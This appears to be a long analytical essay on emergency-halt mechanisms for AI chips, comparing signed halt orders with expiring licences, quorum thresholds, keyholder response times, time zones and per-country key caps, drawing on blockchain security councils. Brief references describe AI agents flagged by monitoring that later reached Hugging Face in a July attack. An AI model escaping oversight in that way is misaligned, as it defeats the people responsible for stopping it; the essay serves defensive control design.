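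The alternative is for the quorum to authorize a single signing service. The speed of a halt then depends on how that authority ends. If it lasts until the quorum cancels it, the keyholders must again collect five signatures quickly, and chips could keep running for up to one licence period after that. If it lapses unless the quorum renews it, three refusals are again enough to stop the chips, but the authority and licence periods add up. With authority that lasts a day and licences that last an hour, a chip could run for 25 hours after the refusal. Shorter licences would barely reduce that delay. The service's own signing devices would also have to enforce the expiry date, because Petrie's blocks count operations and don't track dates.

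NVIDIA already delegates licensing in this way for commercial purposes. Customers can install a licence server in their own data centre, with no connection to the company, and load it by hand with licences downloaded from the company's website. This is convenient for closed networks, but a safety scheme could not copy it unchanged, because the chips' owner would control a stock of licences and a halt would have to wait until they ran out.

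### When a renewal fails

One objection to expiring licences is that they will stop chips when nobody wants them to, because keyholders go on holiday, networks fail and software has bugs. An unsigned halt order does no harm on an ordinary day, but if nobody signs a new licence, a data centre eventually shuts down, perhaps one that serves a hospital.

If people signed the renewals, such failures would be common. Suppose each of the seven keyholders is available for 90% of renewals, and their absences are unrelated. Fewer than five would then be available for about 2.6% of renewals, which at two renewals a day is 19 failures a year. Automatic signers would miss far fewer renewals, but they would introduce other failures. In a round of a billion licences, a fault that affected one in a million would leave about 1,000 chips with an unrenewed block, and those chips would need a second attempt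 before their allowance ran out.

Power cuts are harder to handle. The allowance is zero at power-on, so a data centre with 100,000 chips would need 100 million new licences at once when it restarts. A signing service built for an average of 23,000 a second would need 72 minutes to produce them, even if it stopped serving everyone else.

The usual remedy is to renew early. If owners renewed 12-hour licences when six hours were left, keyholders would have six hours to notice a failure and repair it. Petrie and colleagues propose early renewal for a related scheme, in which developers bind their chips to a rule for a fixed time, because if one party misses the renewal date, the others learn that it may be about to withdraw. But with early renewal, a chip on 12-hour licences would always have between six and 18 hours left, so the average wait for a halt would double from six hours to 12.

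Designers could also make chips slow down instead of stopping when their licences expire. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a GPU without a licence falls to 1% of its performance. This would spare some users, but 100,000 chips at 1% would still have roughly the computing power of 1,000 at full speed, which is enough to run copies of many models.

Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset" that a chip would fall back to, always allowing small clusters and certain approved work. Regulators could sign popular models as safe in advance, so that most chips serving the public would never need a licence. A hospital's software would then keep running after a missed renewal. But the approvals could not be withdrawn, and a model's dangers may be discovered long after its release. If the emergency involved an approved model, refusing licences would not stop that model from running.

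None of this has been tested in practice. Ansari found no prototype for the related idea of training runs that need several parties' signatures, and lists how to handle a signatory who does not respond among the open questions. Under expiring licences, the chips stop by default in that case.

### Using both

Long licences can be combined with a halt order so that each makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. Suppose chips had three-day licences and would also obey an order that set their allowance to zero. Chips that stayed connected would stop once the order was signed and delivered, which took about 70 minutes in the earlier example. An owner who cut the connection would gain at most three days of continuous work. Missed renewals would rarely cause trouble, because keyholders would have days to fix them. The combination works well for accidents in which the operator cooperates. But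 it doesn't meet a two-hour deadline against a hostile owner, and it adds a circuit through which a thief with five keys could stop every connected chip at once.

Another combination sends the halt order to the signing service instead of the chips. The service renews short licences automatically until five of seven keyholders order it to stop. The chips' owner cannot intercept the order because it never passes through the owner's network, and absent keyholders do not cause a halt. A halt takes at most the time needed to collect the signatures plus one licence period. If signing takes 70 minutes, licences of 50 minutes or less would meet a two-hour deadline for busy chips without a reserve.

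But such short licences make the service indispensable. It would have to issue 333,000 licences a second for a million chips, and an hour's outage would stop nearly all of them. Anyone who broke into the service could also keep chips running. Splitting its key among the keyholders' own HSMs would make the key harder to steal, but three keyholders could then cause a halt by unplugging their devices, even if the rule required five.

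A third possibility is to change the licence period with the level of alarm. Keyholders would normally issue three-day licences and switch to hourly ones when something looked wrong. Chips would first use up the allowance they already had, so switching in the middle of an emergency would be too late. Keyholders would have to switch earlier, on weaker evidence. If they had shortened the licences on 27 June, when OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged its agents, every busy chip would have been on hourly renewals by 30 June, 11 days before the agents reached Hugging Face. The on-call staff, who saw no need to stop the test run, might have accepted shorter licences more readily than an order to stop, since the run could have continued.

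## How the size of the threshold changes speed and security

A higher threshold protects against unauthorized halts, because a thief has to steal more keys and a conspirator has to recruit more colleagues. It also slows legitimate halts, because the group has to wait for more signatures, and makes them easier to block, because only *n* − *m* + 1 keyholders are needed to block one. The seven keyholders in the earlier example took between 20 minutes and eight hours to sign. They would have had a valid order after 35 minutes at 3-of-7, 70 minutes at 5-of-7 and eight hours at 7-of-7.

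The worked examples use invented inputs, and their calculations are for halt orders. Under expiring licences, a higher threshold makes a halt easier.

### Enough signatures before the deadline

Suppose each keyholder has a probability *p* of signing before the deadline, and that one keyholder's response has no bearing on anyone else's. The chance that at least *m* of *n* sign in time is then

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *m* to *k* = *n*

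C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* keyholders from *n*. The rest of each term is the probability that one particular group of *k* keyholders signs and the others don't. The sum covers every number of signers that meets the threshold.

If seven keyholders each independently have an 80% chance of signing within two hours, the probability is 27.5% that exactly five sign, 36.7% that exactly six sign, and 21.0% that all seven sign. A 5-of-7 quorum therefore meets the deadline 85.2% of the time and misses it about once in seven requests.

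Lowering the threshold to four raises the success rate to 96.7%, and lowering it to three raises it to 99.5%. Raising it to six cuts the rate to 57.7%, and requiring all seven cuts it to 21.0%.

For a 99% chance that enough keyholders sign in time, each one must do so about 86% of the time with a 4-of-7 threshold, 93% with 5-of-7 and 98% with 6-of-7. These rates are demanding for people with other jobs, and a group that kept only to the 24-hour limit in *Multisig SOP* could fall well short of them.

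### Waiting for the *m*th signature

If *p* is the chance that a keyholder has signed by time *t*, the same formula gives *P*, the chance that the group has its *m*th signature by then. The time of the *m*th signature is the *m*th-smallest of *n* random times, which statisticians call an order statistic.

Its average is easy to calculate if response times follow an exponential distribution, in which short waits are common and long ones increasingly rare. With a mean of 30 minutes for each person, the first of seven signatures arrives after an average of 30/7 minutes, because seven people are working at once. Six people are still working after that, so the next signature takes another 30/6 minutes. In general, for a mean response time μ,

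average wait = μ × (1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *m* + 1))

Collecting enough signatures takes about 23 minutes with a 4-of-7 threshold and 33 minutes with 5-of-7. The last signatures take the longest because few keyholders are left to provide them. In a group of seven, going from six signatures to seven adds 30 minutes. A 9-of-12 threshold takes about 38 minutes, only five more than 5-of-7, because twelve keyholders start at once instead of seven.

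A mean signing time of 30 minutes is optimistic because it implies that 98% of keyholders sign within two hours. If only 80% do, the mean is about 75 minutes and the waits are two and a half times as long. The table shows both cases. Its last column applies the binomial formula to key theft, assuming that each key has an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a year.

| Threshold (of 7) | Blocking set | Signed within two hours (80% each) | Average wait, 30-minute mean | Average wait, 75-minute mean | Thief has enough keys |
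|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Over 99.9% | 4 min | 11 min | 13% |
| 2 | 6 | Over 99.9% | 9 min | 23 min | 0.79% |
| 3 | 5 | 99.5% | 15 min | 38 min | 0.026% |
| 4 | 4 | 96.7% | 23 min | 57 min | 0.0005% |
| 5 | 3 | 85.2% | 33 min | 82 min | Below 0.00001% |
| 6 | 2 | 57.7% | 48 min | 119 min | Below 0.00001% |
| 7 | 1 | 21.0% | 78 min | 194 min | Below 0.00001% |

The slower group needs 82 minutes on average at 5-of-7, comfortably inside two hours, yet it still misses the deadline 15% of the time.

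The exponential distribution is also a poor fit at both ends. It gives a keyholder with a 30-minute mean a 3% chance of signing within the first minute, which is too soon to have read the evidence. Adding a 20-minute minimum for reading and signing would raise all the averages by 20 minutes. The distribution also makes very long delays too rare, since a sleeping keyholder may be out of reach for hours.

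*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) collected 705 attacks and failures in blockchain systems and verified the timing of 52 interventions. Fixed sets of keyholders typically contained an incident about 30 minutes after detection, appointed councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes by a whole community took days or weeks. These results support the general pattern but don't isolate the effect of the threshold, because the fixed sets include both single keys and multisignatures, and the councils differ in mandate and procedure.

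Slower groups did not do worse in that sample. Councils averaged 54.4% and fixed sets 38.0%, on a scale where 100% is complete success. The gap may be weak evidence about either type of group, because there were only nine council cases and different groups handled different emergencies, but it is a reason not to judge a threshold by speed alone.

### Unauthorized halts and blocked halts

Each extra required signature makes it much less likely that a thief can halt the chips. If each key has a 2% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief has enough keys is about 1 in 130 at 2-of-7, 1 in 3,800 at 3-of-7 and 1 in 190,000 at 4-of-7. Above four signatures, independent thefts add little risk, but the chance of a blocked halt keeps growing.

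Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, published a similar calculation for councils that can override the software of a rollup, a network that processes transactions outside the main blockchain and reports the results to it. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) gives each member an independent 10% chance of being "broken", meaning that the member signs wrong orders and fails to sign right ones. A 4-of-7 council has a 0.27% chance of making a wrong decision and the same chance of being blocked from making a right one, because four broken members are enough to cause either. For a 6-of-8 council, the chance of a wrong decision is over 100 times lower, at 0.0023%, but the chance that broken members block a right one is 14 times higher, at 3.8%.

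Adding keyholders can improve speed and security together. Under the same assumptions, a 3-of-7 quorum succeeds within two hours 99.5% of the time, compared with 97.3% for a 2-of-4 quorum, and the chance that a thief has enough keys is 0.026% instead of 0.23%. Going from 5-of-7 to 5-of-9 raises the success rate from 85.2% to 98.0%, and the chance that enough keys are stolen stays below one in two million. However, five people are then a bare majority, and the organisers have to find, vet and train two more independent parties.

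For the same reason, the fraction *m*/*n* is not enough to describe a quorum. Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, look for the best fraction for someone who wants to keep bitcoin safe from thieves without losing access to it. Their owner minimises

expected loss = *V* × (½ *pq* + 1 − *p*)

where *V* is the value of the coins, *p* the owner's chance of having enough signatures and *q* the thief's chance. If both have enough, the owner loses the coins half the time. If the owner doesn't have enough, the coins are lost either way. Ray and Saraswathi assume that *p* and *q* fall as the threshold fraction τ rises, with *p* = 1 − *a*τ²/2 and *q* = 1 − *b*τ²/2. The best fraction is then √((*b* − *a*)/*ab*). With their example values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 2.5, it is about 0.77, which falls between 5-of-7 and 6-of-7.

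Their less obvious result is that better security and easier access both justify a higher threshold. An owner who locks the keys in a safe should require more signatures rather than fewer, because a higher threshold now hinders a thief more relative to how much it hinders the owner. For a chip quorum, this suggests that spending money to make keyholders easier to reach could allow a higher threshold instead of a faster halt.

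The formula itself doesn't transfer well. It treats 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as the same, although at the 2% risk above, a thief would be about 500 times more likely to have enough keys with 2-of-3. It also weights theft and lockout equally, although an unauthorized halt and a missed emergency could do very different amounts of harm.

Elem and Talmon instead add together the standing cost of giving someone emergency powers, the damage that accumulates before they act, and the disruption that the intervention causes. A simplified version can compare thresholds for chips. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an emergency that needs a halt, and that missing it would do as much harm as an unauthorized halt. Using the success and theft rates in the table, the expected yearly harm, as a share of the harm from one unauthorized halt, is 0.79% at 2-of-7, 0.07% at 3-of-7, 0.33% at 4-of-7 and 1.48% at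 5-of-7.

Three signatures remain the best choice unless one kind of error is much more harmful than the other. A threshold of two would be better only if a missed emergency were more than 18 times as harmful as an unauthorized halt, and a threshold of four only if an unauthorized halt were more than 11 times as harmful as a missed emergency. This result depends heavily on the assumption that thefts are independent.

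### When keyholders fail together

Keyholders may share a messaging service, a mobile network, a cloud provider or a type of signing device. If a shared outage cuts off all seven keyholders 5% of the time, no threshold can raise the success rate above 95%. Buterin calls such problems "common mode failures", and his list includes collusion, coercion and a hacking method that works on several members.

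Keyholders are also likely to hesitate together if the report they all receive is ambiguous. Suppose each keyholder has a 95% chance of signing in time in the two-thirds of emergencies that are clear, but only a 50% chance in the ambiguous third. The average is still 80%. The table compares this case with independent responses and with the shared outage.

| Threshold (of 7) | Independent | 5% shared outage | Clear and ambiguous emergencies |
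|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.5% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| 4 | 96.7% | 91.8% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 80.9% | 74.0% |
| 6 | 57.7% | 54.8% | 65.8% |
| 7 | 21.0% | 19.9% | 46.8% |

If keyholders tend to hesitate together, the success rate is lower at thresholds up to five but higher at six and seven, because nearly everyone signs in clear emergencies. If they always acted alike, the success rate would be 80% at every threshold, and requiring more of them would neither slow the halt nor add protection. The figures that assume keyholders act independently therefore overstate both how reliable a low threshold is and how much a high one reduces reliability.

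Correlated theft is the stronger argument for a higher threshold. Suppose three of the seven keyholders use the same model of HSM, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone finds a way to get signatures out of it. At 3-of-7, that flaw is enough for an unauthorized halt. At 4-of-7, the thief also needs one of the other four keys, and at a 2% theft rate per key, there is about an 8% chance that at least one is stolen. With this risk included, the expected loss in the comparison above is 1.07% at 3-of-7 and 0.41% at 4-of-7, so the best threshold moves from three to four.

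In October 2024, for example, attackers stole about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending service, by compromising signers' hardware wallets, small personal devices that hold a signing key. The exploit began at 15:46 UTC, according to Elem and Talmon, and Radiant's council had paused the service on three blockchains by 17:40. By 22:10 the compromised signers had been removed from the multisignature.

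The threshold determines how many keyholders can safely rely on the same equipment or service. In an *m*-of-*n* quorum, a single flaw cannot cause an unauthorized halt if it exposes at most *m* − 1 keys, and a single outage cannot block a halt if it cuts off at most *n* − *m* keyholders. In a 5-of-7 quorum, up to four keyholders could safely use the same model of signing device, but no more than two should depend on the same network or messaging service. In a 3-of-7 quorum, the limits are two for the device and four for the network. Organisers who raise the threshold for security therefore need to spread keyholders across more communication channels, or the group will become less reliable without their noticing.

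### Thresholds in use

Blockchain groups publish their thresholds and often explain why they chose them. Their emergency powers are like a chip halt because several people with separate keys must approve an order quickly, though most of these powers protect money.

Groups that can only stop something have the lowest thresholds. Patka and colleagues rate the impact of an emergency freeze as critical, yet their example needs only two of four signatures. They allow "minimal delays" for checks before a freeze, whereas routine changes get full verification. In March 2024, Liqwid, a lending service that Elem and Talmon describe, gave its core team a kill switch that needs one signature. If the service's price data fails, the team can use the switch to stop transaction processing within 5 to 15 minutes. A separate guardian group can also pause the service with four signatures.

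Groups that can rewrite a system's rules require more agreement. Arbitrum, a large rollup, has a 12-member security council. According to a reply to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), any nine members can change core programs immediately. In April 2026 the council froze more than 30,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, that a thief controlled, by temporarily installing a function that could impersonate the thief's account. According to the reply, the speed saved the money, but nine people can alter the basic trust assumptions of a chain that holds billions of dollars. The council's notice gives the time of the freeze, 11:26 pm Eastern Time on 21 April, but not the time of the first request, so it doesn't show how long the nine signatures took.

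ChainSecurity's *Security Council AIP Smart Contract Security Audit* reviewed a change that raised Arbitrum's threshold for less urgent decisions from seven signatures to nine. The proposal, published on the voting platform Tally, cited the standards of L2BEAT, a site that rates rollups. Buterin summarises those standards as at least 75% approval, with enough members from outside the main organisation to form a blocking set. The organisation that runs a rollup therefore can't reach the threshold with its own people.

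Raising the threshold from 7-of-12 to 9-of-12 makes emergency action slower. If each member has an 80% chance of signing within two hours, the chance of collecting enough signatures in that time falls from 98.1% to 79.5%. If members take an average of 75 minutes to sign, the average wait rises from 61 minutes to 95. One supporter argued in the forum discussion *Constitutional AIP* that nine signatures would ensure prompt action in emergencies and prevent delays if someone could not get access quickly, but the higher threshold is easier to defend as protection against collusion and theft.

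ENS DAO, which governs a naming system for Ethereum addresses, chose a 4-of-8 threshold for a council that can only cancel approved proposals. It reasoned that a higher threshold would make coordination harder and a lower one would leave the organisation exposed if a few signers were compromised. In 2026, avsa.eth proposed in *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)* to keep 4-of-8 for another two years, but the proposal failed. katherine.eth (2026) then proposed in *Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council* a new council with the same power to cancel, a 5-of-8 threshold, a binding agreement for members and a way to remove those who exceed their mandate.

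Security companies give similar advice. Recon's *The Right Way To Multisig* recommends a threshold of around 70% for medium- and high-risk actions and gives 5-of-7 as an example. The table compares several of these thresholds. Its success rates and waits are illustrative and again assume that 80% of keyholders sign within two hours, with a mean signing time of 75 minutes.

| Rule | Used or suggested for | Blocking set | Signed within two hours | Average wait |
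|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-4 | Emergency freeze (Patka and colleagues) | 3 | 97.3% | 44 min |
| 4-of-8 | Cancelling proposals (ENS DAO) | 5 | 99.0% | 48 min |
| 5-of-8 | Cancelling proposals (katherine.eth) | 4 | 94.4% | 66 min |
| 5-of-7 | Medium- and high-risk actions (Recon) | 3 | 85.2% | 82 min |
| 6-of-8 | Overriding a rollup's software (Buterin) | 3 | 79.7% | 91 min |
| 9-of-12 | Emergency changes (Arbitrum) | 4 | 79.5% | 95 min |

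The success rate drops sharply when a keyholder leaves and isn't replaced. If one member of a 5-of-7 group is permanently unreachable, the other six must still supply five signatures, and the success rate falls from 85.2% to 65.5%. Optimism, another rollup, uses a program that lets its council remove inactive members while keeping the approval threshold at 75%, according to a guide that Lewellen co-wrote for the security company OpenZeppelin. Removing a member doesn't always reduce the number of signatures needed, because that number is rounded up. A 12-member group would need nine signatures both before and after removing one person.

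Collecting several signatures in public can also give the target time to act before an order takes effect. Tether issues USDT, a digital currency pegged to the US dollar, and can freeze it in any account. On Ethereum, one of Tether's keyholders publicly submits a freeze, which takes effect only after enough others approve it. AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals* reports a 44-minute gap between submission and freeze in one case, and that account owners moved more than $78 million during such delays.

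But signing delays probably explain only a small part of the money that escapes. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that 7.3% of the USDT accounts studied were already empty when the freeze took effect. For USDC, a rival currency whose issuer needs only one authorized role to freeze an account, the share was 18.7%, although the sample was much smaller. Most of the USDT that left in the three months before a freeze left more than a day ahead, too early for a faster signature to have stopped it. A chip quorum can avoid the public warning by exchanging signatures privately and publishing the order only when it is complete. Otherwise, a hostile operator could use the time between the first and last signatures to disconnect its chips.

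### Fewer signatures to halt, more to resume

Many groups make it easier to stop a system than to restart it, rather than using a single threshold for both. The argument is that a mistaken halt can be reversed, whereas the damage from a missed emergency may be permanent. Lewellen recommends a simple majority for a pause and a higher threshold for changing the system. Arbitrum's council froze the stolen ether on its own authority, but releasing it requires a separate governance decision by the community.

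Buterin uses the same reasoning to answer the complaint that six of eight signatures take too long to collect. He would let any single council member delay withdrawals from a rollup by one or two weeks, giving the others time to act. Recon describes a tool that lets one signer take protective steps the group approved in advance, such as withdrawing money from another service under attack.

But a wrongful halt can do a lot of damage before anyone reverses it. In *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, a discussion on OpenZeppelin's forum, one participant warned that an adversary could time a pause to harm a particular party. If one key were enough to halt chips, a thief who had it could similarly stop a rival's training run at a critical moment. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a million idle chips would waste $2 million an hour, not counting the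 harm to people who depend on the services. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that cutting power to a whole data centre would also stop important non-AI computing, and recommends keeping AI and non-AI computing apart. Sky, formerly MakerDAO, has retired the last-resort shutdown for its digital currency. Elem and Talmon attribute the retirement to the risk of malicious triggering and the difficulty of unwinding the system.

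Several participants in the forum discussion came to favour requiring two signatures for a pause, with signers always on call. If there are seven chip keyholders, each key has a 2% annual risk of compromise, and each keyholder takes 75 minutes on average to respond, requiring a second signature reduces the annual chance of an unauthorized halt from 13% to 0.79% and adds about 12 minutes to the average wait. Requiring a third reduces the chance to 0.026% and adds another 15 minutes. Allowing a single key to trigger a halt therefore saves little time relative to a two-hour deadline and makes an unauthorized halt much more likely.

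The restart threshold determines how many keyholders can make a halt last. Suppose two of seven keyholders can halt the chips and five must approve a restart. Any three can then stop the chips and keep them stopped, because the other four can't supply five signatures. A minority would have the same power under expiring licences. With a restart threshold of four, a lasting halt would take four keyholders. A thief would need four keys instead of five to restart dangerous chips, but if each key has an independent 2% risk of theft a year, the chance of four being stolen is only 0.0005% a year. The lower threshold also cuts the average time to restart chips after a mistaken halt from 82 minutes to about 57.

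Another participant in the forum discussion proposed letting any one member pause a system and any two resume it, so that the others could overrule a rogue member. But the rogue member could pause it again. A stolen key could likewise be used to halt chips repeatedly unless the chips could be updated to reject it, which Petrie's hardwired public keys don't allow, or a small group's halt could be used only once in a set period. With a threshold signature, a chip would also need a separate public key for each threshold, because a single signature doesn't show how many people produced it.

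The threshold could also depend on how much an order stops. Two or three keyholders might be able to halt one data centre, while halting every chip in the scheme would require five. An unauthorized order from only two or three keyholders would then do less harm. In Elem and Talmon's 52 cases, interventions that targeted particular accounts or functions contained incidents in a median of 90 minutes, compared with 114 minutes for those that stopped a whole service or blockchain, and they succeeded at least as often. A narrow halt only helps if the keyholders know which data centre to stop, which took days to establish in the July attack on Hugging Face.

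## Keyholders in different time zones and countries

An 80% chance of signing within two hours is an average over the whole day. Most people are easier to reach during the day than at night, and if all seven keyholders live in one city, they are all hard to reach at the same time. Spreading them around the world avoids this. It also puts them under different governments, any of which might order its keyholders to sign, forbid them to sign or stop them from travelling.

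Keyholders can be in different time zones but under the same government, or vice versa. Paris, Berlin, Rome and Madrid are under four national governments but keep the same time. New York and Honolulu share a national government, but their clocks differ by five or six hours.

### Who is awake

Suppose a keyholder has a 90% chance of signing within two hours when awake and a 50% chance when asleep. For someone who sleeps eight hours a night, that averages about 77%. If all seven keyholders live in one time zone, the binomial formula gives a 5-of-7 quorum a 97.4% chance of signing within two hours by day and 22.7% by night. Practising only in office hours would not reveal the lower chance at night.

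If the keyholders live far enough apart that five are awake and two asleep at any hour, the success rate is 85.5% around the clock. That is lower than the single-zone group's daytime rate but nearly four times its night-time rate, and an attacker who can choose the timing would strike at night. If emergencies are equally likely at every hour, the single-zone group succeeds only 72.5% of the time on average. It would do better than the spread-out group only if more than 84% of emergencies began in its waking hours.

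It is slightly unrealistic to assume that exactly two keyholders are asleep at every hour. Seven people who each sleep eight hours a day need 56 hours of sleep in total, so even if their sleep is spread as evenly as possible, three are asleep for eight hours of the day and two for the other 16. Real keyholders' sleep would be spread less evenly, partly because few people live in the middle of the Pacific. The table assumes keyholders in Washington, Brasília, London, Nairobi, Delhi, Tokyo and Canberra, who all sleep from 11 pm to 7 am local standard time.

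| Keyholders asleep | Hours a day in the seven-city example | Success at 5-of-7 | Success at 4-of-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 3 | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| 2 | 8 | 85.5% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 11 | 72.6% | 93.6% |
| 4 | 1 | 57.9% | 85.9% |
| 7 (single zone at night) | None | 22.7% | 50.0% |

With a 5-of-7 threshold, the seven-city group succeeds 79.9% of the time on average. Its success rate is lowest from 20:00 to 21:00 UTC, when Nairobi, Delhi, Tokyo and Canberra are all asleep. Lowering the threshold to four raises the average to 95.5%, but lets a thief halt the chips with four stolen keys instead of five. Everyone in the group is awake for a joint call during only one hour a day, starting at 12:00 UTC.

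The 50% chance that a sleeping keyholder signs is a guess, and it affects the single-zone group most. If sleeping keyholders silence their phones and their chance of signing falls to 20%, the single-zone group succeeds 0.5% of the time at night, and a group with two members asleep succeeds 71.2% of the time. If loud pagers raise the chance to 70%, the rates are 64.7% and 92.5%.

Spreading keyholders across time zones doesn't help with weekends and holidays, which much of the world shares. OpenAI's monitoring raised its alert on a Sunday, 19 July 2026, at 12:03 UTC, when keyholders in all seven example cities would have been awake.

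Blockchain security councils provide a little evidence about real response times. According to a notice from Arbitrum, its foundation told the security council at 12:23 pm Eastern Time one day in October 2025 that the network needed an emergency upgrade, and the council finished the upgrade at 2:30 pm. Collecting the signatures took at most two hours and seven minutes, since that period includes any technical work after the last approval. The request came at midday in New York, early evening in London and just after midnight in Singapore.

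A request in May 2026 took much longer. Arbitrum reports that the foundation alerted the council at 00:24 British time on 22 May and that the council completed the action about 66 hours later. Sleep does not explain the delay, because midnight in London is early evening in New York and morning in Singapore, and the council spent part of the interval reviewing whether to act on a flaw that had put no money at risk. The freeze of the stolen ether in April took effect at 4:26 am London time, so that action did not wait for morning in Europe or America.

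### Duty rosters

A group can also arrange for people to be on duty at night. Patka, Arone and colleagues, in *Use Case Specific Requirements*, ask emergency signing groups to have enough signers available around the clock to meet the threshold. They encourage spreading signers across different locations to achieve this, and call for paging tests twice a year and an annual simulation with every signer.

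If a halt needs signatures from five of seven keyholders, and only five are on duty while the other two can't be reached, all five have to sign. If each has a 90% chance of signing, that happens 59% of the time. With six on duty, the chance of getting five signatures rises to 88.6%.

Under the draft roster at Threshold DAO, at least three of the four members on call each week must be paid members, who take about 70% of shifts. Members should avoid shifts when they expect to be asleep, and warn the others 24 hours before a long flight. If the members on call each had a 90% chance of signing in time and the other five each had a 50% chance, the group would collect the five signatures for a treasury payment 89.8% of the time. It would collect the six signatures needed to pause a program only 68.8% of the time, although a pause is usually more urgent.

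Institutions can respond more reliably than individuals because they can staff a desk around the clock. Covering all 168 hours of the week at one desk takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. Seven such desks would need about 29 people, and the group would then succeed 97.4% of the time at any hour, even with every desk in the same city. Staffing five of the seven desks takes 21 people and gives a success rate of 85.5% at night, the same as with two keyholders asleep. A regulator that already runs a night desk for other emergencies could add this duty at little extra cost.

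A duty officer helps only if they have the authority to sign. If the officer has to wake the director for permission, the institution is no faster than the director. But when several officers can sign with the same key, an attacker needs to deceive or bribe only one of them. With five officers per key, a group of seven keyholders has 35 people who can sign.

### How many keys one country can hold

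The limits on shared devices and networks apply to countries as well. If no country is to order or block a halt by itself, the number of keys in any country, *c*, must satisfy

*c* ≤ *m* − 1 and *c* ≤ *n* − *m*

The cap is the smaller of the two limits. The minimum number of countries is *n* divided by the cap, rounded up. For a 5-of-7 quorum, the limits are four and two, so no country may hold more than two keys. The group then needs at least four countries, for example with two keys in each of three countries and one in the fourth.

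| Rule | Most keys without power to halt alone | Most keys without power to block alone | Cap per country | Fewest countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4-of-7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5-of-7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6-of-7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 5-of-9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 9-of-12 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

At 7-of-7 no arrangement works, because every keyholder's country can block a halt.

The cap on keys per country only limits countries acting alone. If four countries share seven keys and a halt order needs five, any two countries together hold at least three keys, enough to block the order. Under expiring licences, the same two could stop every covered chip by withholding renewals. If seven countries hold one key each, blocking a halt order takes three countries and issuing one takes five.

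Allied countries may also act together. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the companies that supply advanced chips are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which are all allies. Those five countries could share seven keys without breaking the cap, but a rival of the United States would have little reason to trust the arrangement. Organisers could apply the cap to blocs instead, but a 5-of-7 quorum would then require four blocs, and there may not be that many. A 4-of-7 quorum would require only three, such as two rival blocs with three keys each and a neutral keyholder with one. If the two blocs disagreed, the neutral keyholder would decide, and would come under intense pressure from both.

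Organisers must also decide how to assign keyholders to countries. A government can pressure its residents, its citizens abroad, employees of companies headquartered in its territory, and anyone whose signing device is there. Canada, Britain and the United States could each put some pressure on a Canadian who lives in London and works for an American company. If organisers count only residence, one country may have influence over more keys than the cap allows.

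### Signing groups with rules about country and employer

Some signing groups already limit how many members can live in one country. Optimism's *Security Council Charter v0.1* requires that number to be smaller than the number of signatures needed to act. It also allows only one member with ties to any particular entity, including its employees and affiliates. The country limit prevents members in one country from acting alone, but not from blocking action. At the charter's 75% threshold, a 12-member council would need nine signatures, so eight members could live in the same country, and any four of them could block action by not signing.

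Optimism's rule is lopsided because the aim of its charter is "prioritizing safety over liveness", where liveness means the ability to act when needed. The council mostly approves software upgrades, and users can usually tolerate a delayed upgrade better than a malicious one. But a missed halt could do great harm, so a chip quorum that uses halt orders needs both limits.

The Optimism Foundation checks members' residence privately, so that they do not have to reveal publicly where they live. For a chip quorum, this would also make it harder for an attacker to work out when the group would be slowest to respond. By contrast, IANA, which manages the internet's central registries of names and numbers, publishes the name and country of residence of each community representative who helps guard the root key of the domain name system. This key authenticates the top level of the directory that turns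 web names into network addresses. Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, these details are public because the representatives' role is to give the public confidence in the key.

An HSM holds the root key, and unlocking it takes three of seven smart cards, each assigned to a different representative, according to a presentation by RIPE NCC (2020), the European registry for internet addresses. IANA looks for the broadest cultural and geographic diversity among the representatives, who serve as outside witnesses. It excludes anyone from ICANN (the non-profit that coordinates internet names), its affiliate PTI and the company Verisign, which are all involved in managing the root zone.

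These criteria set no numerical limit per country. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) records that in April 2020, three of the seven representatives for the facility in Culpeper, Virginia, lived in the United States. That exceeds the cap of two per country for a 3-of-7 rule, so those three could have unlocked the device without anyone from abroad. They could not have used the key on their own, because a signing ceremony also requires staff in several other roles, which ICANN disperses to reduce the risk of collusion.

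The Internet Computer, a blockchain network that runs programs on machines in many countries, has faced the same problem with hardware. Its machines work in groups, typically of 13. *IC topology series*, a set of forum posts that began in 2023, explains that ideally each machine in a group would be in a different country. The network had more than 1,200 machines, but they were in only 15 countries, with too many in the United States and Switzerland, so the proposal was to allow two per country in each group.

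A participant in the forum discussion *Subnet Management* calculated that if each country hosts at most two machines in a group of 13, the five an attacker needs to take over the group must come from at least three countries. With at most two keys per country, the five keys needed in a 5-of-7 chip quorum must also come from at least three countries. The participant added that countries are harder to diversify than cities, data centres or operators. A chip quorum needs only four to seven countries, so persuading governments to take part would be harder than finding enough of them.

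Concern about a single government was part of the motive. In *The State and Direction of Decentralization & Nodes on the Internet Computer*, a user imagined that many machines had started up in China in 2018, shortly before a crackdown, and asked what would stop one country from taking the network offline. A commenter on the topology posts worried that two machines with different operators in different countries might belong to people who could easily collude, a risk that a cap per country doesn't address.

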